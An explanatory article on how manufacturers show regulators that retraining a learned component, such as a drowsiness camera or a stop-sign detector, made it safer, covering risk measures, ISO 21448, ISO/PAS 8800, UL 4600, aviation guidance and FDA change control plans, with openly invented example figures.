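# Showing regulators that retraining made a machine-learning system safer

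## What does it mean to say that retraining made a model safer?

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Cars, aircraft and medical devices now contain such components. When one makes dangerous errors, engineers usually collect the errors, train the model further on similar cases and release a new version. The manufacturer then has to persuade a regulator that the new version is safer than the old one. This is harder than it looks, because a model can improve greatly on every kind of case that worried its makers and still fail more often in use.

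One example is a camera on a car's instrument panel that watches the driver's face. A neural network, a learned component made of many layers of simple adjustable units, decides from each image whether the driver is drowsy, and if so the car sounds an alarm. The network does well when the driver looks ahead, but it makes many errors when the driver wears sunglasses or turns their head so that one eye is hidden. The figures given later for this camera are imaginary, but real networks have similar problems. IEE, a supplier of car sensors, develops drowsiness and gaze detectors of this sort, and Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) studied how its networks go wrong in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) count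 a fully turned head among the conditions likely to make a drowsiness network fail. They also drew sunglasses onto pictures of drivers to cause failures in a related network that estimates head position.

### Training, testing and retraining

To build the network, engineers assemble training data, here thousands of face images labelled with the correct answer, and adjust the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, until its answers mostly match the labels. They then run it on test data, a separate labelled set, and count the errors. If there are too many, they retrain the network. At IEE, according to Fahmy and colleagues, engineers gather new images, usually from the field, label them, and run the network on them to find the ones it gets wrong. They may duplicate those images to have enough of them. They then resume training from the existing weights, usually on a mixture of the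 old data and the new images, and run the test set again.

That second test means little if the test images have influenced the training. The team should therefore use sequestered test data, which it keeps away from everyone and everything involved in training. It should also set the pass mark, called the acceptance criterion, before it tests the new version. The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) notes that Britain requires safety cases in nuclear energy.

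### The unsafe inputs

The camera's input space is the set of all images it could receive in its permitted conditions of use. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,082 forms. Hardly any of those would look like a person in a car, but the ones that do are still far too many to test. The unsafe input space, U, is the part of the input space where the network's output is wrong in a way that could lead to harm.

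Many errors are only a nuisance. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of a seat sensor that misreads objects on a child seat, which may happen often but causes false alarms rather than hazards. For the drowsiness camera, U would certainly include sleepy drivers whom the network classifies as awake. It is less clear whether U should include alert drivers who get a false alarm, since a driver who tires of false alarms may switch the system off. Engineers have to decide for themselves which errors belong in U, and the relevant car standard, ISO 21448, helps less than one would expect. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that several of its central terms depend on "hazardous behaviour", a phrase that neither it nor its sister standard, ISO 26262, defines. They suggest defining it as behaviour "which can lead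 to a hazard".

Nobody can observe all of U. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) treats every possible input to a program as labelled either success or failure. Testers learn the labels only of the inputs they run. If they knew all the labels, the paper notes, they could fix the program without any testing. Attaoui and colleagues' drowsiness network got 506 of its 4,232 test images wrong, and those 506 definitely belong to the set of failing inputs. They provide some evidence, but no certainty, about how the network would perform on a driver unlike any in the test set. Bertolino and Strigini note in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that testing cannot prove a program free of faults unless it covers every possible input.

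Engineers try to generalize beyond the sample. They look for triggering conditions, which are features of the situation that bring out a dangerous error, and sort failures into root cause clusters, which are groups that share a likely cause. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, turn these clusters into explicit rules, such as a head rotated beyond 60 degrees while the light comes in at an angle of more than 45 degrees. Such a rule marks off a region of the input space, but it only estimates where the network fails, because the network will get some images inside the region right and some outside it wrong.

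Someone or something must also decide whether an answer is wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, call this judge the oracle and warn that real oracles both miss failures and report false ones. For example, two people labelling images might disagree about whether a half-closed eye belongs to a drowsy driver.

### Three meanings of "we reduced it"

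A manufacturer who claims to have reduced the unsafe input space could be claiming containment, a smaller volume or a lower probability.

Containment means that the new unsafe set lies wholly inside the old one, so retraining repaired some failures and created none. Frankl and colleagues define a "fix" this way. This is a very strong claim, because it means the new version cannot fail more often for any driver, whatever the pattern of use. But if there is a single regression, an input that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong, then the new version is worse in a use where that input comes up all the time. Frankl and colleagues assume containment to keep their mathematics manageable, and they acknowledge that real changes to programs may violate it. Containment is more doubtful for a neural network, because retraining on turned heads shifts weights that the network also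 uses for faces looking straight ahead.

Volume is how much room U takes up, measured either by counting images or by ranges of head angle and lighting. It is easy to picture but a poor guide to accidents. It depends on how it is measured, since a region that looks large in degrees of head rotation may hold few distinct images. It also leaves out how often each input turns up. A simulator that IEE used spread head angles evenly from 160 to 220 degrees, so very few of its pictures showed a head at either extreme. Fahmy and colleagues (2020) warn that a network tested on such pictures may look very accurate on average and still be unsafe whenever the driver turns their head.

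Probability brings in actual use. The operational profile gives the frequency of each kind of input in real use, as a probability distribution over the input space. Adding up the probabilities of all the unsafe inputs gives the probability of failure on demand, or pfd, the chance that the system fails on one input drawn at random from real use:

pfd = Σ P(x), summed over every input x in U

Here P(x) is the chance that the next input is x. Counting images gives the same sum with every image treated as equally likely, which is never true on a real road. The measure suits systems that only occasionally have to act, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. For software that runs continuously, such as flight control, engineers normally use failures per unit of time, according to *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A driver camera falls between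 these two cases. Its successive frames are nearly identical, so a thousand errors in a row may produce only one missed warning, and Littlewood and Strigini advise treating a stretch of such readings as a single input.

### Risk, and an example where the fix backfires

A regulator cares about people getting hurt, so probability matters more than volume, and even probability needs a correction for how bad each failure is. ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk in ISO 21448 as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For a learned component one can write this as

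risk = Σ P(x) × S(x), summed over every input x in U

where S(x) is the severity of an error on x, meaning the harm one should expect to follow from it on average. S(x) varies a good deal. One of ISO's own examples is a car that steers itself on the highway under the driver's supervision, with a camera checking that the driver pays attention. Harm requires several things at once: the driver is inattentive, some condition keeps the camera from detecting it, and some other condition sends the car along a wrong path. Most of the camera's errors will therefore pass without consequence.

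The factors can also depend on one another. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic*, note that ISO 21448 requires an argument about risk to allow for the statistical link between meeting a triggering condition and being in a scenario where harm can follow. For example, a drowsy driver's head may well slump to one side. Turned heads would then be more common when the alarm matters, and their frequency in ordinary driving would understate the danger.

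Now the invented figures. Suppose, to begin with, that all errors are equally severe.

| View of the driver | Share of use | Old error rate | New error rate | Old errors per 100,000 views | New errors per 100,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 95 | 1,425 |
| Head turned | 4% | 20% | 5% | 800 | 200 |
| Sunglasses | 1% | 50% | 10% | 500 | 100 |
| All views | 100% | 1.395% | 1.725% | 1,395 | 1,725 |

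As the engineers wanted, retraining cut errors on turned heads to a quarter of their old rate and errors with sunglasses to a fifth. But the pfd rose from 1.395% to 1.725%, which means nearly a quarter more failures than before. The two repairs removed 1,000 errors per 100,000 views, while the seemingly small rise in the error rate on ordinary views, from 0.1% to 1.5%, added 1,330. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, repairs are judged by the total probability of failure they remove, minus whatever the changes add, regardless of the number of fixes. The error rate on ordinary views could have risen to about 1.15% before it cancelled the whole gain.

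A test on equal numbers of ordinary views, turned heads and sunglasses would have missed this. The average error rate would have dropped from 23.4% to 5.5%, and the new version would have looked much better. Only an average that weights each view by its share of real use describes what happens to drivers.

However, modest changes in the assumptions would reverse this verdict, and a regulator would want to know how large they must be. With sunglasses still at 1%, the two versions have the same pfd when drivers turn their heads in about 6% of views instead of 4%, and above that the new version is better. Few manufacturers could measure such a share to within two percentage points without a serious study of their customers. The new version also carries less risk, despite its higher pfd, if an error on a turned head does more than about 1.55 times the harm of any other error. That ratio is plausible,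 because a driver with a turned head is probably not watching the road.

Retraining can also affect drivers differently. For someone who always wears sunglasses and looks ahead, the error rate falls from 50% to 10%. For someone who never wears them and seldom looks aside, errors rise about fifteenfold. A fleet average can hide both changes, which is one reason to want something close to containment as well as a lower total. ISO defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts", so people have to judge how much risk is too much, with no formula to settle it.

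### Known and unknown danger

ISO 21448 is more realistic than the example so far because it assumes that no one knows all the error rates. The standard deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the system's specification or performance is not good enough for the situation. It divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

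For the drowsiness camera, area 1 (known, not hazardous) would hold the daylight views of a forward-facing driver that the team has tested and found safe. Area 2 (known, hazardous) would include turned heads and sunglasses. Area 3 holds hazardous scenarios that nobody has discovered, perhaps a pattern of light through a sunroof that makes closed eyelids look like open eyes. Area 4 holds harmless scenarios that nobody has examined.

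In drawings of the scheme, the size of an area stands for the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, as Reichenbächer and colleagues stress, so a small area 3 could still hold most of the danger. ISO 21448 does not give the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), so the manufacturer has to estimate both. Shrinking the hazardous areas is not enough by itself, because a camera that sounded the alarm at every image would never miss a sleeping driver. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) therefore also requires the system to remain reasonably available for use.

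*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes finding a hazard as moving a scenario from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating the hazard as moving the scenario from area 2 to area 1. Retraining on observed errors is mitigation. It needs examples of failures that somebody has already seen, so its direct effect is on area 2. For area 3, the standard relies on verification and validation to find unknown hazards.

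Retraining has side effects on area 3, some good and some bad. A network retrained on a few thousand images of turned heads will probably do better on turned heads it has not seen, because machine learning is meant to generalise from examples. It is hard to predict how far the benefit will extend, and there is no particular reason to expect it to cover the sunroof case.

The table shows the harmful side effect. Before retraining, nearly all ordinary views were safe, and the team had tests to support that. But the team ran those tests on the old version, so they don't show that the retrained model in the car is safe on ordinary views. Its new failures on those views are hazardous and nobody has seen them yet, so they belong in area 3 until someone tests ordinary views again. A team that reruns only the tests with turned heads and sunglasses will find area 2 much smaller, but will still list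 ordinary views as safe.

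## What evidence do safety standards ask for from a learned component?

Whether a team retests its camera on ordinary views after retraining depends largely on its procedure, which usually comes from a technical standard. Committees of engineers write these standards, and manufacturers follow them to show customers, assessors and regulators that they took the accepted precautions. The best-established standards for software that can hurt people are IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems across industry, and ISO 26262, which adapts it to road vehicles. Neither was written with neural networks in mind.

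### Why the older standards fit badly

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which deals with hazards caused by broken parts or programming mistakes. Suppose a car has to cut engine power whenever the driver brakes hard. The team writes this down as a requirement, a programmer writes a few lines of code to carry it out, and a tester runs cases that exercise those lines. An assessor can then follow the links from the hazard to the requirement, the code and the test, which engineers call traceability. If someone later edits those lines, comparing the old and new files shows exactly what changed, and the team can use the same links to work out which tests to repeat.

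A requirement can't be traced to the code that implements it when the component is a drowsiness network. The requirement might be to recognise closed eyes behind sunglasses, but no line of code and no readable group of weights does that. The code multiplies and adds numbers, and a good network and a dangerous one can run on identical code. Processing one photograph executes nearly all of it, so code coverage, a common measure of how thorough tests are, gets close to 100% after a single image without showing whether the network can handle sunglasses. Comparing versions doesn't help either, because retraining can shift millions of weights by small amounts, and nobody can tell from a list of those shifts which drivers they will affect. A safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*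 (2025), and nobody has that knowledge of a trained network.

The standards also have gaps in coverage. A network can classify a sleepy driver as alert even when nothing has broken and the code is correct. ISO 21448, which divides known and unknown scenarios into four areas, covers such errors. But UL Solutions, a company that sells safety assessments, notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 addresses the malfunctions and development cycle specific to machine learning.

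The older standard still applies to everything around the network, since the camera's processor can fail and its ordinary code can contain bugs. ISO has begun to revise that standard, and in October 2024 it registered a new edition of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9*, which covers safety analyses.

### Triggering conditions and numerical targets

A manufacturer that follows ISO 21448 first describes what the function should do and where, then looks for weaknesses and the triggering conditions that expose them. For the drowsiness camera, the first piece of evidence would be a list of triggering conditions, such as turned heads, sunglasses and low sun, each with an estimate of what could go wrong on the road.

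The next item is a record of what the team did about each entry. Retraining is one option, but the clause on modifications in ISO (2022) also has headings for restricting the function, handing authority back to the driver and dealing with foreseeable misuse. A team that cannot make its network read eyes behind dark lenses could have the car alert the driver that monitoring is unavailable, which might be safer than another round of training. After a modification, the team must update the specification and design that the analysis started from, then repeat the analysis, so a retrained network has to be analysed again.

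In ISO 21448, an "acceptance criterion" is a level of risk that the manufacturer can defend as reasonable, such as one dangerous missed warning in ten million hours of driving. A "validation target" is the amount of evidence needed to show that the system meets the criterion, such as a set number of test-driving hours without a dangerous missed warning. The manufacturer has to derive both, perhaps from accident statistics or from how well human drivers do.

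Finally, the team addresses the unsafe scenarios it has not found. ASAM, a car-industry standards body, describes the foundation of the whole process in *Automotive Industry Insights* as proof that the function behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown, unsafe ones. A test report can support the first claim, but the second needs something like a long run of ordinary driving in which few new kinds of failure turned up. The later clauses of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) cover this residual risk, a recommendation on whether to release the function, and a process for resolving problems found in use.

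ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate abuse of the system or older functions with well-trusted test methods, such as airbags and stability control. In October 2025, ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision, and by July 2026 a second edition was at the working-draft stage. The 2022 edition remains current.

### A standard for learned components in cars

ISO first dealt with learned components in cars at length in *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which engineers call ISO/PAS 8800. PAS stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and applies to any AI that can affect safety in a mass-produced road vehicle, except mopeds. One of its examples is an engine controller that uses AI to tune its own performance, which ISO 21448 would not cover. For some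 simple kinds of AI, it treats ISO 26262 as sufficient.

Two of its annexes show how much the older method has to change to cover machine learning. One reviews ISO 26262 for gaps in how it applies to machine learning. The other tries to identify the "software units" inside a neural network. Testers can check the units of ordinary software separately, but a network has no obvious equivalent.

The main body of ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a safety life cycle, with documents due at each stage. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes most of them. At the start, the team defines the input space and the safety requirements. It also lists the component's known insufficiencies and the parts of the input space where each occurs. This list comes close to describing the known unsafe input space. If the component meets its requirements in only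 part of the input space, the team must report this to the people designing the rest of the vehicle, who may be able to compensate.

The data have their own life cycle. The team must analyse how flaws in a dataset could lead to a breach of the safety requirements, write data requirements that guard against those flaws, and trace each one to a safety requirement. This lets an assessor trace safety requirements through the data instead of the code. An assessor who cannot find the weights that handle sunglasses can still find the data requirement about sunglasses, the images the team collected to meet it, and the results on a separate set of such images. This link is weaker than a link to code, because a line of code causes the required behaviour, while collecting images only makes it likely that training will produce that behaviour.

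Testing must cover both the component alone and the system around it, and every component test case needs a pass/fail criterion. Once the vehicle is on the road, the manufacturer collects field data, evaluates the risks found in it, chooses countermeasures and periodically re-evaluates the whole safety argument. One heading in this part of the document reads "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", so a retrained component goes through validation and approval again. The data life cycle must also account for shortcomings that appear after deployment.

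ISO is already replacing this document. It marked the document for revision in February 2026 and dropped its proposals for a new two-part specification; the proposal for the general requirements part ended on 16 March. On 7 October 2026, it instead registered two projects for full international standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will cover definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will cover general requirements for any technology. Further parts are to add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. A separate project, begun in June 2026, will apply the existing specification to a range of automotive cases. For now, a manufacturer with a retrained network has only the 2024 text to work from.

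### What the evidence looks like for a stop-sign detector

Hawkins is a safety specialist at the University of York and sits on the British committee that shadows ISO's work in this area. He wrote his example for the British Standards Institution, about a network that finds stop signs in video from a self-driving vehicle's camera. The example covers one pass through development, without monitoring or retraining in the field, but a retrained network would need the same kinds of documents.

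A vehicle-level analysis under ISO 26262 first sets how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. The team derives three requirements for the network from that limit, the vehicle's speed and braking, and the number of video frames in which each sign appears. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres on the vehicle's path. It may falsely report a sign in fewer than 1% of the frames without one. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

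These figures mean little outside this vehicle. At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, so a camera taking 30 frames a second would capture the sign in about 170 frames, and the network could miss it in eight of them without harm. The network could also report a nonexistent stop sign every three or four seconds and stay close to the 99% limit. That would be intolerable if the car braked each time, so the design relies on later stages to filter out most of the errors by combining many frames with other data.

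A good assessor should notice that the 95% requirement doesn't limit how the misses are distributed. A network that misses one frame in twenty at random would find practically every sign. But a network would also score about 95% if it detected nineteen signs perfectly and missed the twentieth in every frame, and it would send the vehicle through a junction. Hawkins rightly has the system's designers specify how many detections each sign needs, but a percentage of all frames can't show whether each sign gets that many. The team would also have to show how the misses cluster.

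The team next translates the three requirements into a measure that suits the network, mean average precision. This is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its reports are right and how well it draws a box around each sign. The score must be at least 0.90, and must stay there across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. Because the score combines several things, a network could find fewer signs and still score the same if it also gave fewer false reports. Hawkins accepts that the team has to justify the threshold against all three original requirements.

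The data came from about 52,000 camera images of German roads and covered 43 classes of sign, although the vehicle was meant for Britain. Hawkins gives five example requirements and explains how the team checked each one.

| Requirement for the data | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Images represent what the vehicle's own camera will see | Used a different camera, with comparable performance and the same resolution |
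| All signs occur on UK roads | Removed images of signs that Britain does not use |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the people doing the labelling and checked random samples |
| Equal numbers of every sign | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs |
| Examples of every viable combination of conditions | Found too little heavy rain and added synthetic images |

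The last requirement covers many more cases than it first appears to. The table of conditions has four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for daylight, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. Across 43 classes of sign, that comes to 74,304 cases. Some are not viable, but the total is more than the number of photographs in the collection. The team probably could not have collected even one real example of each combination for each sign, so they filled some gaps with simple mathematical models of fog and with generative AI for rain and glare. People then checked random samples of the AI-made images. An assessor would have to decide whether a network's performance on artificial rain is good evidence of how it will perform in real rain.

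The team built the model by further training a network that had already worked in a self-driving truck. They logged their decisions and the reasons for them. They trained many candidates, kept those that met the requirements on internal test data, and chose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false reports.

People who had taken no part in development assembled the final test set. They added images at the extremes of the specified ranges, and combinations that human drivers or earlier automated vehicles found hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. This is a good way to look for weaknesses, but the average score on such a set does not estimate the failure rate in use, just as testing the drowsiness camera on equal numbers of each view did not. The stated aim was for the network to do no worse in fog than a competent human driver. The evidence is a curve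 showing that the chosen model keeps a score of 0.9 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the team's scale. Hawkins gives no results from human drivers for comparison, and does not say how 0.5 corresponds to the "high" fog in the requirements. He suggests that a finding like this might lead the team to renegotiate the requirements, for example by limiting the vehicle to lighter fog.

### Watching the vehicle after release

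UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. It covers vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision, so it would apply to the vehicle with the stop-sign detector. It does not apply to the drowsiness camera, because it does not cover the alertness of human drivers. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) says, however, that parts of the standard might help with less automated vehicles. The third edition, the most recent one listed in the ANSI standards store, added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

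Most of UL 4600's 291 pages list points that a safety case should address, graded from mandatory to recommended, along with pitfalls to avoid. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who led the drafting, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that developers need to address only the points that matter for their vehicle, and that the standard is long so that they don't miss any.

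UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false and someone has to act. For the stop-sign detector, the claim might be that the vehicle misses no more than the permitted number of signs per 1,000 miles, and the SPI could count the misses by comparing the network's detections with a map of known signs.

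In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen's software and self-driving companies, went through UL 4600 clause by clause to work out the reasoning behind these indicators. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators are meant to warn of harm beforehand, for example by counting how often a vehicle's fail-safe cuts in unexpectedly. The standard does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with what later happened, and correcting the indicators when they were wrong.

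Several clauses apply directly to retraining. Developers must mitigate the risks of software updates and consider whether the SPIs also need to change. They must also record which version of a component each piece of SPI data belongs to. Without version labels, a company might credit a retrained stop-sign network with the old network's good record, and a rise in misses could go unnoticed in the combined average for months.

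Ratiu and colleagues point out that a breached SPI shows that a claim is false, but a claim can also be false when its SPI has not been breached. The map-based count, for instance, would not include a missed stop sign that was too new to be on the map. They list eleven ways the reasoning could fail. The system and its surroundings may be too complex for any set of indicators to cover, a leading indicator may trip too late for anyone to respond, and the response itself, such as lowering speeds or closing off an area, may not be enough. Their partial remedy is a second layer of monitors that check the indicators. One of these trips when a vehicle causes harm although no lower-level SPI had tripped. This reveals a gap in the warning system, but only after the harm has occurred.

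### Automated driving and aircraft

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (April 2025), is a technical specification that covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system. An annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the learned parts. ISO/TS 5083 also covers the vehicle-level hazard analysis that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out. A team retraining a stop-sign network would follow ISO/PAS 8800 for evidence about data and testing, and would use the vehicle-level analysis to judge whether a change in the network's errors matters.

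Aircraft makers face a stricter version of the same traceability problem. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for airliner software, developers of critical software must trace the code to requirements and show that tests exercised its structure. For learned components, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a substitute called learning assurance in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. The applicant defines the conditions in which the component will work, shows that the data cover them, keeps the training and test data independent, records how it trained the model, and provides evidence that the model will perform on new inputs. The applicant also checks that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the version the engineers trained, since converting a network to run on different hardware can alter its outputs.

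The concept paper is guidance for projects that want to try the approach. In November 2025, EASA took a more formal step by opening a consultation on detailed specifications and acceptable means of compliance for trustworthy AI in aviation. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of aviation's technical standards, were still drafting a joint standard at the end of 2025, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain machine learning. Its first version focuses on models that finish learning before they enter service, so a retrained model would count as a change to the product and need new evidence.

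### Which of these documents bind

None of the car standards described here is law in itself. ISO's standards and UL 4600 are voluntary, and the word "shall" in them binds only a company that claims to conform. They can gain force when a carmaker writes a standard such as ISO 26262 into its contract with a supplier, when a regulation refers to a standard, or when a court treats a widely used standard as a sign of what a careful manufacturer would have done. The regulations a vehicle must meet to go on sale are separate and legally binding.

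Aviation standards are closer to legal requirements. European safety regulations bind anyone who wants to certify an aircraft. EASA's acceptable means of compliance are not binding, but an applicant who prefers another method has to persuade the agency that it meets the same rule, so most use the accepted one. If EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration recognise ARP6983/ED-324 as an acceptable means of compliance, applicants will find it hard to avoid even though it is formally voluntary.

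### An argument or a pass mark?

None of these documents gives a maximum failure rate for networks that applies to every product. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) stated that UL 4600 sets no pass or fail criteria for safety and does not cover acceptable levels of risk. Instead, the developer has to argue that its own product is safe enough.

ISO defends this approach in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, arguing that applications vary so widely, and the technology changes so fast, that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would lead to an acceptably low risk. The stop-sign detector supports this argument, because its 95% requirement depends on the vehicle's brakes, its camera and the stages that process the network's output. A truck with a longer stopping distance would need a different figure, and so would a car that also looks up stop signs on a map. A single figure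 would be too lax for some vehicles and needlessly strict for others. It would also give companies a reason to train their networks specifically for the official test.

A company can write a bad safety argument that looks like a good one. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor to review the safety case. However, the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor may work for the developer and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Experts from the development team judge the technical substance. The developer does not have to show the case to the public or any outside party. UL describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

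Bad safety cases have passed review before. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, the Ministry of Defence and an independent adviser had all been involved in its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. A team that has spent months retraining a network could make the same assumption.

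Assessors can also disagree in good faith. One might accept the stop-sign detector's haze curve because thick fog is rare where the vehicle will drive. Another might reject it because the requirement included high fog, which the evidence does not clearly cover. Without an agreed level of acceptable risk, they cannot settle the disagreement from the documents. Companies seldom publish their safety cases, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

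Still, the standards do call for numbers, which narrows the disagreement. ISO 21448 has targets, ISO/PAS 8800 requires criteria for every component test, and every safety performance indicator (SPI) needs a threshold. But the standards don't provide a number from outside the company. Regulators could set one for narrow functions where vehicles are much alike, and rely on argument for the rest.

An outside rule for retraining would be fairly easy to write, because the old version provides a benchmark. A regulator could require a lower estimated risk overall and no material rise in errors under any listed condition, without first deciding how much risk is acceptable across the industry. That rule would have blocked the retrained version of the imaginary drowsiness camera, whose error rate on ordinary views rose fifteenfold, if ordinary views were listed. But it would also allow a small improvement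 to a camera that should never have been on sale, so the manufacturer would still have to argue that the new version is safe enough in its own right.

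## When does a retrained model need new approval, and what must be filed?

A rule requiring each new version to be compared with the old one is most useful if someone outside the company sees the comparison. The kind of product and where it is sold mostly determine whether anyone does, and whether they see it before the public gets the new version. The makers of a hospital monitor, a car sold in Germany and a car sold in Texas would have to file very different things, even if they had all retrained their networks to fix the same sort of error.

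### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed rules on retraining. Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires clinical evidence.

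Under all three routes, the FDA assesses a device at one moment and assumes it will stay largely the same. If the maker of a 510(k) device plans a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it must file a new 510(k) and wait for clearance. The threshold is lower for a PMA device, where nearly any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplement. The maker makes the initial judgement about which kind of change it has, and records smaller changes in its own files. Retraining to remove dangerous errors will usually cross the threshold, because it is meant to change how safe the device is.

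In 2022 Congress added section 515C to the federal device law, which lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application if it follows the plan exactly. The FDA reviews the method and the pass marks before release, and the company later decides whether each retrained model has passed.

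In August 2025 the FDA issued its current guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced the December 2024 edition. The overall scheme did not change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the August text as having the same three parts, four protocol components and six worked scenarios as the earlier edition. The guidance is not binding, but a plan becomes binding once the FDA authorises it, because it is then part of the legal description of the device.

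### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the Description of Modifications, lists each change the company intends to make, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. The company must state whether people or software will install the changes, whether every device will get the same version, and how often it will release updates. The FDA wants a small number of specific, testable changes, so "improve the model as data arrive" would not qualify. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

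The second part, the Modification Protocol, describes how the company will develop, test and release each change. In the third, the Impact Assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks. It compares the unchanged device with a version containing each change on its own, then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. Two changes that are harmless alone could be dangerous together, for example if one makes an alarm less sensitive and the other makes it wait longer before sounding.

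One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the drowsiness camera. Software in an intensive care unit reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable, but it gives too many false alarms. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data until false alarms fall significantly, while keeping its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the retrained model passes, the maker updates the label, tells users, records the change and releases it without a new application.

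In a second version of the example, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The company can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Brown and Szewczyk describe a similar limit for software that examines skin lesions. A plan can cover extending the software to more smartphones with good enough cameras, but not turning it into a product for patients.

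### What the protocol must settle in advance

The protocol has four components, and the FDA recommends that the company address all of them for every planned change. In the first, data management, the company explains where new data will come from, which patients they will represent, how experts will decide the correct answer for each case, and how it will keep the test data isolated from development. The FDA generally expects test data to come from several hospitals that did not supply the training data, since a model can learn the quirks of a hospital's equipment. If a company plans to use one test set for several updates, it should explain how it will keep developers from learning too much about that set from the results.

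In the second component, which covers retraining practices, the company identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining. The FDA's examples of triggers are a set amount of new data, drift in the data, or a calendar date. For the intensive care alarm, a trigger based on errors might be 200 confirmed false alarms from at least ten hospitals. Setting the trigger in advance makes it harder for a company to wait for a convenient batch of data before retraining.

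Performance evaluation is the third component, and the most important one for a claim of greater safety. The company writes down the study design, the measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria before it has a new model to test. It must also check that the change has not worsened performance in areas it was not meant to affect. In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version.

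Both comparisons matter, as some invented figures for the alarm show. Suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies, the permitted loss is three percentage points, and three successive updates detect 88%, 86% and 84%. A company that compared each update only with the previous version would release all three, leaving the device six points worse than the one the FDA authorised. Comparing with the original would block the second update, which is four points worse. If instead the first update raised detection to 96% and the second lowered it to 90%, the second would match the original, but hospitals already using the first would lose six points.

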